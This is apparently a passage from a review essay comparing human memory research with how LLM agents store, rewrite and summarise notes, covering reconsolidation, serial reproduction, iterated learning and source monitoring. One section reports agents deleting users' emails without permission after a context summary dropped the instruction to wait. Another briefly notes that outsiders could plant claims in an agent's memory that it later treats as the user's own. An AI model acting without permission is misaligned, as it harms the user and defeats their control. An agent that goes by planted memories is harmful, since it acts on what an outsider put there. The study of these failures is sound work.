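Defenders of reconsolidation reply that recall makes a memory changeable only under certain conditions, which the failed replications may not have met. The most discussed condition is surprise, or prediction error, the gap between what the reminder leads a person to expect and what then happens. With too little surprise, the brain has no reason to update the memory. Too much surprise, according to *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, tends to create a separate new memory and leave the old one unchanged. *Dissociable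 memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales* suggests this is because an old memory can be updated only if the old and new events seem to have the same underlying cause. For example, a friend who thinks the user hates flying might revise that belief on hearing that the user flew to Bergen without complaint, but might remember the news separately if told that the user has taken up skydiving.

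A memory's age and strength may matter too. Several of the animal studies that Luyten and colleagues cite found the effect harder to obtain with old or strong memories, although the 14-day-old memories in Nader's rats were still vulnerable.

Some conditions of this kind probably exist, but they make the theory very hard to test in people. As *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* notes, researchers can't observe a human memory becoming unstable, so if an experiment fails, critics can always say the memory never became unstable. The evidence for the conditions is also shaky. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* reports a laboratory's failure to repeat its own earlier result on surprise, but the control groups didn't behave as they should have either, so the failure is hard to interpret. Chalkia and colleagues sensibly point out that searching for conditions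 is worthwhile once somebody has an effect that reliably appears, and nobody seems to have one in people yet.

### Errors that pass from one recall to the next

A memory can drift through repeated recall even if reconsolidation theory turns out to be wrong. In their 2025 review *The cognitive neuroscience of memory representations*, Rugg and Renoult distinguish the dormant trace from the active memory, the mixture of stored detail and general knowledge that a person builds when a cue activates the trace. The brain may then encode that mixture again, which can reinforce the old trace, replace it, or add a duplicate beside it.

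Over many recalls, this produces a chain in which each recall can draw on the one before. A person's memory of a childhood birthday may rest on a trace formed the last time they talked about it. If the friend in the earlier example tells somebody that the user "got stuck in the snow once", she may later recall her own remark and mistake it for something she was told. By then her original memory may be gone, or it may survive and need only a better cue, and an outside observer can't tell which.

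People can rebuild a memory at recall and still get it right, so this evidence doesn't show that they usually misremember. In Hardwicke's experiments, people reproduced strings a day after learning them with an average similarity of 0.75, even though the strings were meaningless and general knowledge could not help rebuild them. Forgetting also differs from distortion. People recalled little in the conversation experiment that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues cite, but that doesn't show how much of what they did recall was right.

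### What happens when an agent reads

In Du's equations, only the update function *U* can change the stored text. The function *R* selects entries from the store *M* and the model interprets them, but neither step changes the original on disk.

Selection varies a great deal, though. A common method represents the query *x* and each entry *v* as lists of numbers, scores how similar they are, and returns the best *k* matches:

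$$R(M,x)=\text{TopK}\big(\{\text{sim}(x,v)\}_{v\in M},\,k\big)$$

If the agent is asked to book a winter trip, it will probably retrieve the note "does not fly". If it is asked the next day to plan a treat for the user's birthday, it may retrieve the note about liking trains but miss the one about planes, and suggest a balloon ride. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that the memory had changed, even though the file was the same on both days.

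Interpretation also varies, even when the agent retrieves the same line. For example, the model's judgment of the nine-hour train journey is lost with the context, and it may judge the journey differently in the next session. The human findings about cues and filled gaps therefore apply to an agent that only reads, but the findings about recall changing the memory don't, because one reading has no effect on the next.

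Some systems keep a score for each entry and raise it when the entry proves useful, so reading an entry can affect later selection without changing its text. This roughly resembles the way recall strengthens a person's memory. Many agents also save the conclusions they draw from their notes. If an agent appends "user won't accept long train journeys" as a new note, it has done what Rugg and Renoult call duplicating the trace, and the old note, which contradicts the new one, remains. If it overwrites the old note, it has replaced the trace. Anyone who kept the earlier text can compare the two versions to see which happened, whereas researchers studying people have to infer this from later performance.

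### Systems that edit what they have just read

Some developers want recall to change what is stored. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system with six components modelled on the brain, including one called reconsolidation. After the system retrieves a memory, the memory stays modifiable for 60 minutes by default. If new information arrives in that time, such as a contradiction, the system blends it into the old content. How strongly it does so depends on confidence, recency and how severe the contradiction is.

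In the theory behind the 60-minute rule, a stable memory in the brain resists change until recall opens it up. But a database entry can be changed at any time unless somebody withholds permission, so the rule restricts editing to entries the agent has recently used. That restriction may be reasonable for software, since those entries are the ones the current conversation is about, but the rat experiments add no support for it.

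The design also departs from research on how surprise affects human memory. If large surprises tend to produce a separate memory, a system modeled on human memory should keep a severe contradiction as a new entry. Blending "does not fly" with "flew to Lisbon yesterday" gives something like "sometimes flies", which is vaguer than either and loses the date of the change.

Kerestecioglu and colleagues tested reconsolidation by switching it on and off. They used 500 questions, each about a history of roughly 50 chat sessions. A version that only removed duplicates answered 76.8% correctly without reconsolidation (95% CI 73.0 to 80.4) and 75.8% with it (95% CI 72.0 to 79.6). The difference is five questions, and the intervals overlap almost completely. A version that merged memories much more aggressively scored 48.4% without reconsolidation and 48.8% with it. Plain retrieval from the unprocessed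 history scored 78.4%.

They explain that the benchmark avoids contradictions between sessions, so the component has nothing to resolve, and they accordingly call it part of the design rationale and claim no evidence for it. The explanation is reasonable but perhaps a little generous, because one of the benchmark's question types is "knowledge update", where a component for replacing stale facts should help if it helps anywhere. Accuracy on those questions fell from 83.3% to 80.8%, which may well be noise. The test also can't settle whether such editing distorts memories. In the evaluated version, the component runs fixed algorithms on scores and numerical representations of text, and no language model composes new wording. This left little opportunity for the typical human error, in which general knowledge gets mixed into the record.

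### Reconstruction that leaves the store alone

A paper from June 2026 takes the opposite approach, despite a title that sounds like a claim about changing memories. Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, object that most systems choose what to fetch from the query alone. In their system, MRAgent, each choice also depends on what the search has found so far:

$$\text{passive: } \{v^{(1)},\dots,v^{(T)}\}=\pi_p(x)\qquad\quad \text{active: } v^{(t)}=\pi_a\big(x,\,S^{(t-1)}\big)$$

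Here *S* is the evidence gathered up to the previous step. The store is a graph in which short tags connect cues, such as names, to descriptions of events. The model starts from the cues in the question, selects promising tags, reads what they lead to, drops irrelevant branches, and uses the rest to find new cues. In one example, the answer is something a woman called Caroline did around the time of Nate's video game tournament. A similarity search returns many results about tournaments but none about Caroline. MRAgent finds the month, July, in the tournament entry and then searches for Caroline in July. The paper reports improvements of up to 23% over strong competing systems on two benchmarks of long conversations.

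This resembles human recall, where one recovered detail brings back the next, but the system mainly reconstructs the route to the evidence. Each step updates the list of candidates and the evidence collected so far, without changing the graph. If the model takes a wrong turn at July, that answer suffers, but the mistake doesn't carry over to the next search.

Which human predictions an agent inherits therefore depends on what its builder lets an access change:

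| Design | What one access can change | Human prediction that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reads text files and saves nothing | Nothing in the store | Answers depend on the cue, and typical details fill the gaps |
| Appends its conclusions as new notes | Adds an entry | A mistake in one answer can return in later ones, though the original survives |
| Edits entries it has just retrieved (Kerestecioglu and colleagues) | The entry itself | The most-used memories change most, and the conversation at hand leaks into them |
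| Searches a graph step by step (Ji and colleagues) | Only the evidence for the current answer | An early detail steers the rest of the recall |
| Merges new material with related old entries (the "evolution" step in Hu and colleagues) | Nothing on reading, since the change comes with the write | Similar new material alters old memories, whether or not anyone recalls them |

The third row is the only one in which retrieving an entry exposes it to change. The entries an agent consults most are likely to be the ones that matter most, such as a standing instruction or a user's firm limits, and this design gives them the most chances to pick up errors. An entry that is not retrieved avoids this kind of editing, although a scheduled rewrite can still change it.

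## Summaries written from earlier summaries

An agent's memory most resembles a person's when it is rewritten on a schedule. If nobody kept the January transcript, the shortened line about flights is the only record of what the user said, and the next rewrite has to be based on that line. Psychologists have studied chains like this, in which each version is based on the previous one, since 1932, and a mathematical result predicts their eventual outcome.

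### Passing a story along

Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist at Cambridge, used two methods to study how people's memories of stories change. In repeated reproduction, one person reads a story and then writes it from memory several times over days, months or years. In serial reproduction, the first person's version goes to a second person who has never seen the original, the second person's version goes to a third, and so on. The best-known story he used was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale with many details that made little sense to British readers. Their versions grew shorter and more ordinary, and "canoes" tended to become "boats".

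For more than sixty years nobody replicated Bartlett's results on repeated reproduction, and some who tried concluded that it might be impossible. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely and succeeded. People recalled the story after 15 minutes and again after a week, and those the researchers could still reach recalled it again after six months. Over time they forgot more, and a growing proportion of what they wrote was distorted. After long delays they also added statements of their own.

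In other studies, however, people remembered more of a poem or a set of pictures on later tests. Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the conflicting results mainly to the time between tests. Bartlett's own participants also remembered better than his study's reputation suggests. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) finds several examples of detailed and accurate recall in his data.

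*Bartlett revisited* (2014) directly compared serial reproduction, in which material passes from person to person, with repeated recall by one person. Serial reproduction lost more of the material and produced more distortion relative to what was still correct. This makes sense because a person recalling a story for the fifth time still has some trace of the original, while the fifth person in a chain has only the fourth person's version.

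An agent that rewrites its notes combines features of repeated and serial reproduction. The same model writes every version, as in repeated reproduction. But its weights contain no trace of the January remark, so it relies entirely on the previous text, as in serial reproduction. The nearest human equivalent, and the easiest case to analyse, would be a chain of people who all think the same way and have never seen the original.

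### Where a chain ends up

In iterated learning, each learner sees some data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and generates data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, had languages in mind, which children learn from people who once learned them the same way, but their mathematics doesn't depend on the subject. Each learner starts with a prior, *P(h)*, which is the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, the probability after seeing the data *d*:

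$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these posterior probabilities, a step called sampling.

Suppose that at some point in the chain, the probability of each hypothesis equals its prior probability. Then the probability that the next learner picks hypothesis *i* is

$$\sum_{d}P(i\mid d)\sum_{j}P(d\mid j)P(j)=\sum_{d}P(i\mid d)P(d)=\sum_{d}P(d\mid i)P(i)=P(i)$$

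So once a chain's distribution over hypotheses matches the prior, it stays there. The chain also gets there from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't simply alternate between them. The prior influences the result at every step, while the original evidence enters only at the beginning.

The note about flying can serve as an example. Let A be "the user does not fly" and B "the user flies if there is no other way". B is true, but the model finds A more typical and gives it a prior of 0.8, against 0.2 for B. Each learner receives one signal that is 90% reliable. The first signal comes from the user, and each later one comes from the previous learner. A learner who receives a signal for B believes it with probability

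$$P(B\mid b)=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69$$

A signal for A leaves B with a probability of only 0.03. Taking both possible signals into account, a learner whose predecessor held B will also hold B with probability 0.626, and one whose predecessor held A will switch to B with probability 0.094. The chance that the chain holds B after *n* steps is therefore

$$P_n(B)=0.2+0.8\times0.532^{\,n}$$

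where 0.532 is the difference between those two probabilities. This gives 0.63 after one step, 0.32 after three and 0.21 after eight. By then the user's remark has almost no influence on the note.

Now suppose somebody had kept eight separate signals from the user, seven of them for B. A reader with the same prior who sees all eight has odds for B of

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{7-1}\approx 133{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

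The comparison is a little unfair, because the reader has eight signals from the user and the chain had one. But if each learner in the chain also gets a fresh signal from the user and gives it the same weight as its predecessor's, the chance of B settles at about 0.57, which is much better than 0.2 but still far from certain. Each learner uses its fresh signal once and passes on only a guess, so the signals don't accumulate.

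These results rest on three assumptions: all the learners share the same prior, each learner sees only its predecessor's output, and that output is noisy. A shared prior is doubtful for people but reasonable for a single model rewriting its own notes. The noise matters because if every learner copied the note word for word, the chain would keep its first hypothesis.

The result also depends on the assumption about sampling. If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis, each one in this example adopts whichever hypothesis its signal favours, and the chain drifts towards 50–50. But with a prior of 0.95 for A, the first learner would choose A whatever the user said, and so would all the others. It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model resembles when it rewrites a note, so the numbers above illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

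There is some evidence that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn how one quantity depends on another from the previous person's answers. As the answers passed from person to person, they settled on what the learners were inclined to expect.

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in which an agent rewrites its memory of "I like mild spicy food" several times until it records a love of very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. They reason that if each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, then *T* rewrites add at most *T*ε, and checking the notes against an unchangeable log every *N* rewrites keeps the total near *N*ε. This follows from their assumptions, one of which is that the check works. But in the flying example most of the damage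 happens in the first three steps, so a check every ten rewrites would come too late.

### Chains that keep learning

In Bartlett's chains, people passed on only what the first person had read. An agent usually keeps working, so each new note can also draw on new experience, and chains of people do well under those conditions. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) put 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives in each, and wrote a message about every game for the next player. They could edit, extend or delete the message they had received, which was already in the text box. Part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did.

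The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. About 80% of the edits, counted by character, were additions, and the most successful players made the most changes. In most games, the average chain got as far as the average person in a separate group who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly as many lives.

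The editable message probably helped knowledge accumulate. Sometimes a player failed at the first level of a game that the previous player had finished, but much of the message survived, and the next player could finish the game again. Tessler and colleagues call this design a kind of ratchet and leave open whether messages written from scratch would accumulate knowledge as well.

A computer version of the experiment, *Language and Experience* (2025), found that simulated players also improved over ten generations in every game they hadn't mastered at the start. They had setbacks too. Some games could be won in two ways, and a message that described only one steered later players away from the other.

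A chain can therefore improve as long as new evidence keeps coming in, but it may still learn less from that evidence than a single learner who remembers everything.

### Eight lives and a 300-character note

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures the difference for language models using 56 small text worlds built with hidden rules. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one other move first. The agent isn't told any of this, or what the goal is. It scores 0 to 5 depending on how far it gets before its life ends.

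Each world comes with a designer's note that states all its rules in at most 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and in 0.6% without it, so the rules fit into the space and a model can use them. The layout changes from one life to the next, so only rules are worth passing on, not memorized routes.

Liu then compared four ways of playing eight lives:

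| Condition | What the player has from earlier lives | What the note's writer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the life just played |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the records of all lives so far |
| Record relay | The complete records, with no note | – |
| Memory | Everything, because one agent plays all eight lives | – |

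All six models learned less in the relay than in the memory condition. The best-scoring model, gpt-6-astra, averaged 4.12 marks over the last four lives in the relay and 4.57 with memory, while gpt-6.1-sol averaged 3.77 in the relay and 4.41 with memory. In the relay, each model lost between 19% and 48% of what it gained from its full history. The eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life for four of the models, and matched the single agent's second or third life for the other two.

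Neighbouring conditions differ in only one respect, so Liu could split the loss into three parts. With *M*, *F*, *C* and *R* for the average marks under memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay:

$$M-R=\underbrace{(M-F)}_{\text{changing the agent}}+\underbrace{(F-C)}_{\text{compressing once}}+\underbrace{(C-R)}_{\text{compressing repeatedly}}$$

Liu ran all four conditions with three models, each on the ten worlds where it had lost the most:

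| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total loss in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

A new agent that reads the complete record does about as well as the original agent, or slightly better with gpt-6-astra. Summarizing the record in 300 characters lowers performance, but for the two stronger models, most of the loss comes from writing each note from the previous one. Writing a note of the same length from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for gpt-6.1-sol and 82% for gpt-6-astra. It recovered only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, apparently because that model is worse at summarizing long records.

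The 70% figure may be a little high because Liu picked worlds where the relay had done badly, and some of those results will have been bad luck that wouldn't recur under any condition. Across all 56 worlds, letting gpt-6.1-sol's writer read the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or about 61%. The confidence interval for the 0.39 runs from 0.15 to 0.64.

Liu also graded the notes fact by fact. If one of gpt-6.1-sol's notes had a fact right, the next note did too in 89% of cases. If a fact was missing, it appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. The chain kept conclusions well but was bad at reaching them. A rule that takes several lives to work out begins as a few puzzling observations. The writer doesn't know that these observations matter and leaves them out, so the next agent can't combine them with its own. In worlds that gpt-6.1-sol solved alone within two lives, the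 relay lost only 0.03 marks.

On its ten worst worlds, gpt-6.1-sol's relay score rose from 1.65 to 3.83 when its notes could run to 1,500 characters, probably because longer notes have space for raw observations. Asking for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did not raise the score, which was 1.57.

Liu considers the result a version of what iterated learning predicts. The loss of evidence fits that prediction, but the experiment provides little evidence of whether the notes drift toward what a model already expects. Liu gave the objects in these worlds made-up names so that the models couldn't fall back on what they already knew, and the late notes of the two strongest models misstated only about 5% of the facts. A model would have far more prior expectations to draw on when writing notes about a user who doesn't like flying.

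Tessler's human chains did about as well as individuals and Liu's AI chains didn't, but these results don't establish that people are better at passing on what they know, because the experiments differed in other ways. Tessler's players had two lives each and could pass on a route through a level. They also edited an existing message, though this difference seems less important, since asking gpt-6.1-sol to revise the inherited note only raised its score from 1.65 to 1.98. Liu's worlds have an interface for human players, so researchers could test people on the same tasks.

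### Notes that get worse with more experience

Rewriting can also spoil knowledge that an agent already has. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions and had it write lessons for itself, in one of two ways. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. When it updated its notes after each puzzle, it solved only 10 of the 19 by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles it failed, but according to the results, about 54% is the share it still solved.)

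The contrast is less dramatic in repeated runs. Over ten of them, the model averaged 70.0% with notes written in one pass and 55.8% with notes updated puzzle by puzzle. And because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, the perfect starting score was partly built in. A larger set of 33 puzzles gives firmer evidence:

| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once |
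|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Notes after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Notes after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

The first row still benefits from the choice of puzzles, but that choice can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%, which is between two versions of the notes. Similar gaps appeared in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where notes updated in batches scored 17 to 38 points below notes written from all the experience.

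Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which the lessons go wrong:

1. **The model groups the wrong experiences together.** When it could choose what to store, it needed 71 steps before its store covered all six types of puzzle. When it had to write lessons at every step, it often merged different types into one.
2. **The lesson loses the conditions under which it applies.** Advice from tasks about moving an object then misled the agent on tasks where it also had to clean the object first. The line about winter flights lost "if there is another way" in the same manner.
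3. **The lesson fits its examples too closely.** After a run of similar puzzles, the agent could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

More capable agents also have this problem. The researchers let four models manage their own notes freely over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without notes, peaked at 80% with them, and ended at 68%. GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44% and fell back to 22%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so its notes still helped at the end, although the paper describes all four models as finishing at or below their starting level.

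To find out which part of the process does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
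| Keep the raw record and write no lessons | 76.6% |

With no memory, the model scored 38.6%. The paper calls rewriting in place the most damaging single step. The best evidence is the gap of about 21 points between the first and third rows, which differ only in whether the model may edit an entry. But hiding the old entries from a model that can only add new ones raised accuracy by 20 points, so reading its earlier lessons seems to have done about as much harm as rewriting them. Just switching to an append-only store raised accuracy by under 7 points, no more than the usual variation between runs in the first row.

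Append-only writing therefore protects the old entries, but it doesn't stop a bad lesson from influencing the next one. Hiding the old entries isn't practical because the model then has no access to what it has already written. When it processed eight puzzles at a time, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries and eventually exceeded its context limit.

The raw record did best here and didn't get worse over time. It also did well in ALFWorld, where GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 91% of tasks with the complete logs in its context, compared with 57% to 75% with three published methods for writing lessons. Results were mixed on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps. For two of the four models, a lesson-writing method did better than the raw record. Puzzles also suit raw records unusually well because a correct solution never goes out of date, unlike a user's travel preferences. Ding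 and Wu's results suggest that a full history has its own drawback when facts change.

Builders who cite the brain as a reason to consolidate may be copying only half of it. Zhang and colleagues point to a theory in which a fast system stores individual episodes and a separate, slow system extracts general knowledge, so that new learning doesn't overwrite old. An agent that has to turn every experience into a lesson and then discard the experience has only the slow system. When the researchers let an agent keep, delete or summarize episodes, it kept most of them unchanged and generally did better than one that had to summarize everything.

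### Instructions that drop out of a summary

An agent may need several lives to understand a rule it has to discover, but a single summary can lose even an instruction the user stated directly. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a conversation grows too long for the context and the system replaces it with a summary. This happens within a session rather than in a memory store, but the operation is much the same.

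The experiment followed up on a February 2026 report by an alignment director at Meta, whose agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions until the system summarized the conversation. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing.

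In a larger test, the researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. Results varied widely, and one model kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98% depending on the type of conversation and the prompt. Summaries of shorter conversations kept far more. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of 126 instructions that people had written in real software projects.

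The summarizer probably drops the instruction to wait because its prompt is to keep the information needed to continue the task, and "clean up the inbox" makes sense without that instruction. The summary can therefore look complete. Bartlett's readers similarly dropped details that didn't seem to belong in the ghost story, but no one was relying on their versions to carry out a task.

The remedy that worked was to keep these instructions out of the summary. A small model read only the user's messages and added any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the system attached to each summary. The lists contained more than 90% of the instructions, and on test questions the agent then followed them 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%. Because the list only grows, it will need a way to record when the user lifts an earlier instruction, for example by saying "go ahead", but adding this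 is easier than recovering a lost instruction.

### Evidence that a designer can keep

The friend who heard the remark in January can't hear it again. People's memories drift partly because people can't keep the raw evidence in their heads.

Liu recommends that an agent's designer keep the raw record outside the context and give it to whatever model writes the next summary. This uses storage but no extra space in the working context. Du likewise advises backing up running summaries with an external store of complete records. The model's expectations would still influence each summary, but the model would weigh them against all the evidence each time, and errors in one summary would not have to pass into the next.

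A model that reads the full record still has to decide what to leave out, and Liu's figures for compressing once show that this does some harm. After a few years, the record will be too long to read at once, and a search may miss the passage that matters. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually need general lessons for this reason. One compromise is to rewrite less often and from more material. In their experiments, GPT-5.4 reached 59.0% when it updated its notes after every 32 puzzles and 43.2% when it updated them after every puzzle.

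Anthropic's dreaming procedure accepts at most 100 past sessions per rewrite. If an agent has 100 or fewer, a developer can supply all of them every time, which comes close to Liu's compaction relay. Once it has more, the developer has to leave some out, and the model gets information about those only from earlier notes.

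## Keeping or losing the source of a memory

Once a transcript is gone, or is too old to be included when the notes are rewritten, an agent can tell who said something only if its notes record it. The first rewrite of the note about flying left out when the user had said it. The remaining line, "User prefers not to fly in winter", could equally have come from the user, a travel website's guess about the user, or the agent's own reasoning. People also lose track of where their memories came from, and psychologists know a good deal about how this happens.

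### How people judge where a memory came from

Source monitoring means judging whether one saw, heard, inferred or imagined something one remembers. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that psychologists still use, and applied it to eyewitness testimony, accidental plagiarism and fiction that people come to believe. An encyclopedia article with the same title gives everyday examples, such as wondering whether one took a pill or only thought about taking it, or telling a joke to the person one heard it from.

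On this account, people usually have to work out where a memory came from. *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring* explains that memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and other perceptual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the thinking that produced them. A vivid memory therefore feels like a memory of a real event. People also consider which source would be plausible. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people who decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics. They can do this without remembering reading it. They will usually be right, but they can be wrong when a newspaper prints something that doesn't fit its politics.

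Because of this extra work, people often remember what they learned but not how. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that sources are harder to remember than the items themselves, and that poor attention during learning harms memory for the source more than memory for the item. *Who Said What?* describes the extreme case, in which a person knows something but has no memory of learning it.

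The best-known demonstrations come from misinformation experiments. People in these experiments usually witness an event, receive false information about it, and then try to recall the original event, according to *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* In 1978, Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed 195 students slides of a car accident. Some students saw a red Datsun at a stop sign and others saw it at a yield sign. A later question mentioned one of the two signs in passing. When the students then had to pick the slide they had seen, 75% chose correctly if the question had mentioned the right sign. If it had mentioned the wrong one, 41% did, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing.

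Students who never noticed the sign may have reasonably trusted the question, without confusing it with what they saw. But later experiments that ruled out guessing still found that people misidentified the sources of their memories. In 1989, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then had them read a description that mentioned objects not in it. They tended to claim objects from the text when asked only whether they had seen each object, but not when asked where they remembered it from. They had enough information to identify the source correctly, but didn't use it until the test made them think about the source.

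Misleading details from a source that people distrust do less harm at first, but over time the link between a detail and its source weakens, and the detail becomes easier to believe.

### What a line of text leaves out

An agent reading an unlabelled note has fewer cues about its source than a person has with a vague memory. The agent can't judge by vividness, because a sentence the user spoke and a sentence the model inferred look the same in a text file. It can only judge by plausibility, and the most plausible source of a statement about where the user lives is the user.

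A text store can avoid the problem by recording each entry's provenance, meaning where the statement came from, who made it and when. Nobody has to infer the source of an entry that reads "User lives in Seattle. Source: user, 3 March, session 212."

That advantage over human memory depends on whether the model that writes the note records the source and whether the model that reads the note takes the source into account. Neither is certain, and the model in Ding and Wu's test had trouble telling who had said what even when it could read the full history.

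### One claim, two speakers

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested both steps with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. They illustrate the problem with a note saying that the user lives in Seattle, which might develop in two ways:

| | The user said it | A third party said it |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | The user mentions living in Seattle | A document the agent looks up mentions that the user lives in Seattle, and the user never comments on it |
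| Note that loses the source | "The user lives in Seattle." | "The user lives in Seattle." |
| Note that keeps the source | "The user stated that they live in Seattle." | "A third-party report says that the user lives in Seattle." |
| Later request to fill in the user's home city | The agent can enter Seattle | The agent should ask first |

If a note doesn't record its source, the agent can't tell whether it may change the user's profile on the third party's word, though that party may well be right. An outsider could also exploit the missing source to plant a claim that the agent later treats as the user's own.

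The benchmark contains 350 such pairs. Zhan and colleagues took 50 customer-service conversations from airlines, shops and telecom companies, and made seven pairs from each, one for each kind of claim they tested. In one half of each pair, the claim might be a third party's report about the user, a procedure from an outside document, or a suggestion from the assistant that the user never accepted. In the other half, the user makes the same claim directly. Everything else stays the same, including the later request, which leaves out the detail the agent needs. The details are invented, such as a home city called Asterhaven, so the agent can get them only from memory.

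The researchers then had seven models write memories from these conversations using seven sets of instructions. They adapted five sets from the memory systems Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and wrote the other two themselves. All seven sets ran in the same simple setup, so the results apply to the instructions, not to the complete products.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model turned at least some claims the user had never made into plain facts, preferences, decisions or rules. This happened to 17.8% of such claims on average. The rate depended more on the model than on the instructions. It averaged 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reached 44.3% when Gemini used the Letta instructions. Another model judged the outcomes, and the average hardly changed when two more models checked the doubtful cases.

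The 17.8% understates how readily models drop a source, because it is a share of all the claims, including the 74.0% that the models didn't store. They stored 8.2% with the source intact and 17.8% without it, so more than two-thirds of the stored claims had lost their source.

GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions was the only combination to score zero, but it stored none of the 350 claims from other sources, so it had none to mislabel. This was partly by design, because those instructions limit memories to what the user and the assistant say, and most of the claims came from documents and tools. But GPT-5.5 also left out nearly half of the claims that users made themselves. With the Graphiti instructions, it stored 46 of the claims from other sources and dropped the source from 23 of them.

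Because of omissions, the error rates also hide a difference between two sets of instructions. LangMem's include a request to caveat reported or uncertain information, while one of the researchers' own sets prohibits adding provenance. The error rates are almost identical, at 16.0% and 16.4% of all claims, but models given the LangMem instructions stored about twice as many claims from other sources and dropped the source from 47% of them, compared with 96% under the other set.

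Models misrecorded some kinds of claim much more often than others. They stored a third party's report as a fact about the user in 39.1% of cases, and an outside procedure as a standing rule in 34.2%. They stored an option that a tool had found as the user's decision in only 2.4% of cases, mainly because they rarely stored such options at all.

### Asking the writer to keep the source

To distinguish forgetting a claim from forgetting its source, Zhan and colleagues marked the important sentence in each conversation and told the models to store it. They then repeated this, also telling the models to preserve who said what and whether the user agreed.

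| Instructions to the writer | Stored claims from other sources | Stored them without the source |
|---|---|---|
| Store what will be useful | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| Also store the marked sentence | 83.5% | 55.8% |
| Also preserve the source | 82.5% | 9.9% |

The percentages are shares of all claims from other sources. Asking for the source cut the errors from 55.8% to 9.9% without making the models store noticeably less. In the Asterhaven example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "The user's home city is Asterhaven" with either of the first two sets of instructions. With the last set, it attributed the claim to a third-party report.

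Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying models. That fits GPT-5.4 mini, which still dropped the source in 29.7% of cases after being asked to keep it. It fits Gemini 3.1 Pro less well, because Gemini had the worst average under ordinary instructions but dropped the source in only 2 of 350 cases when asked to keep it, the fewest of any model. Gemini could evidently keep track of the speaker, but did so less reliably without the request. The 9.9% is probably optimistic for everyday use, because nobody marks the important sentences in a real conversation.

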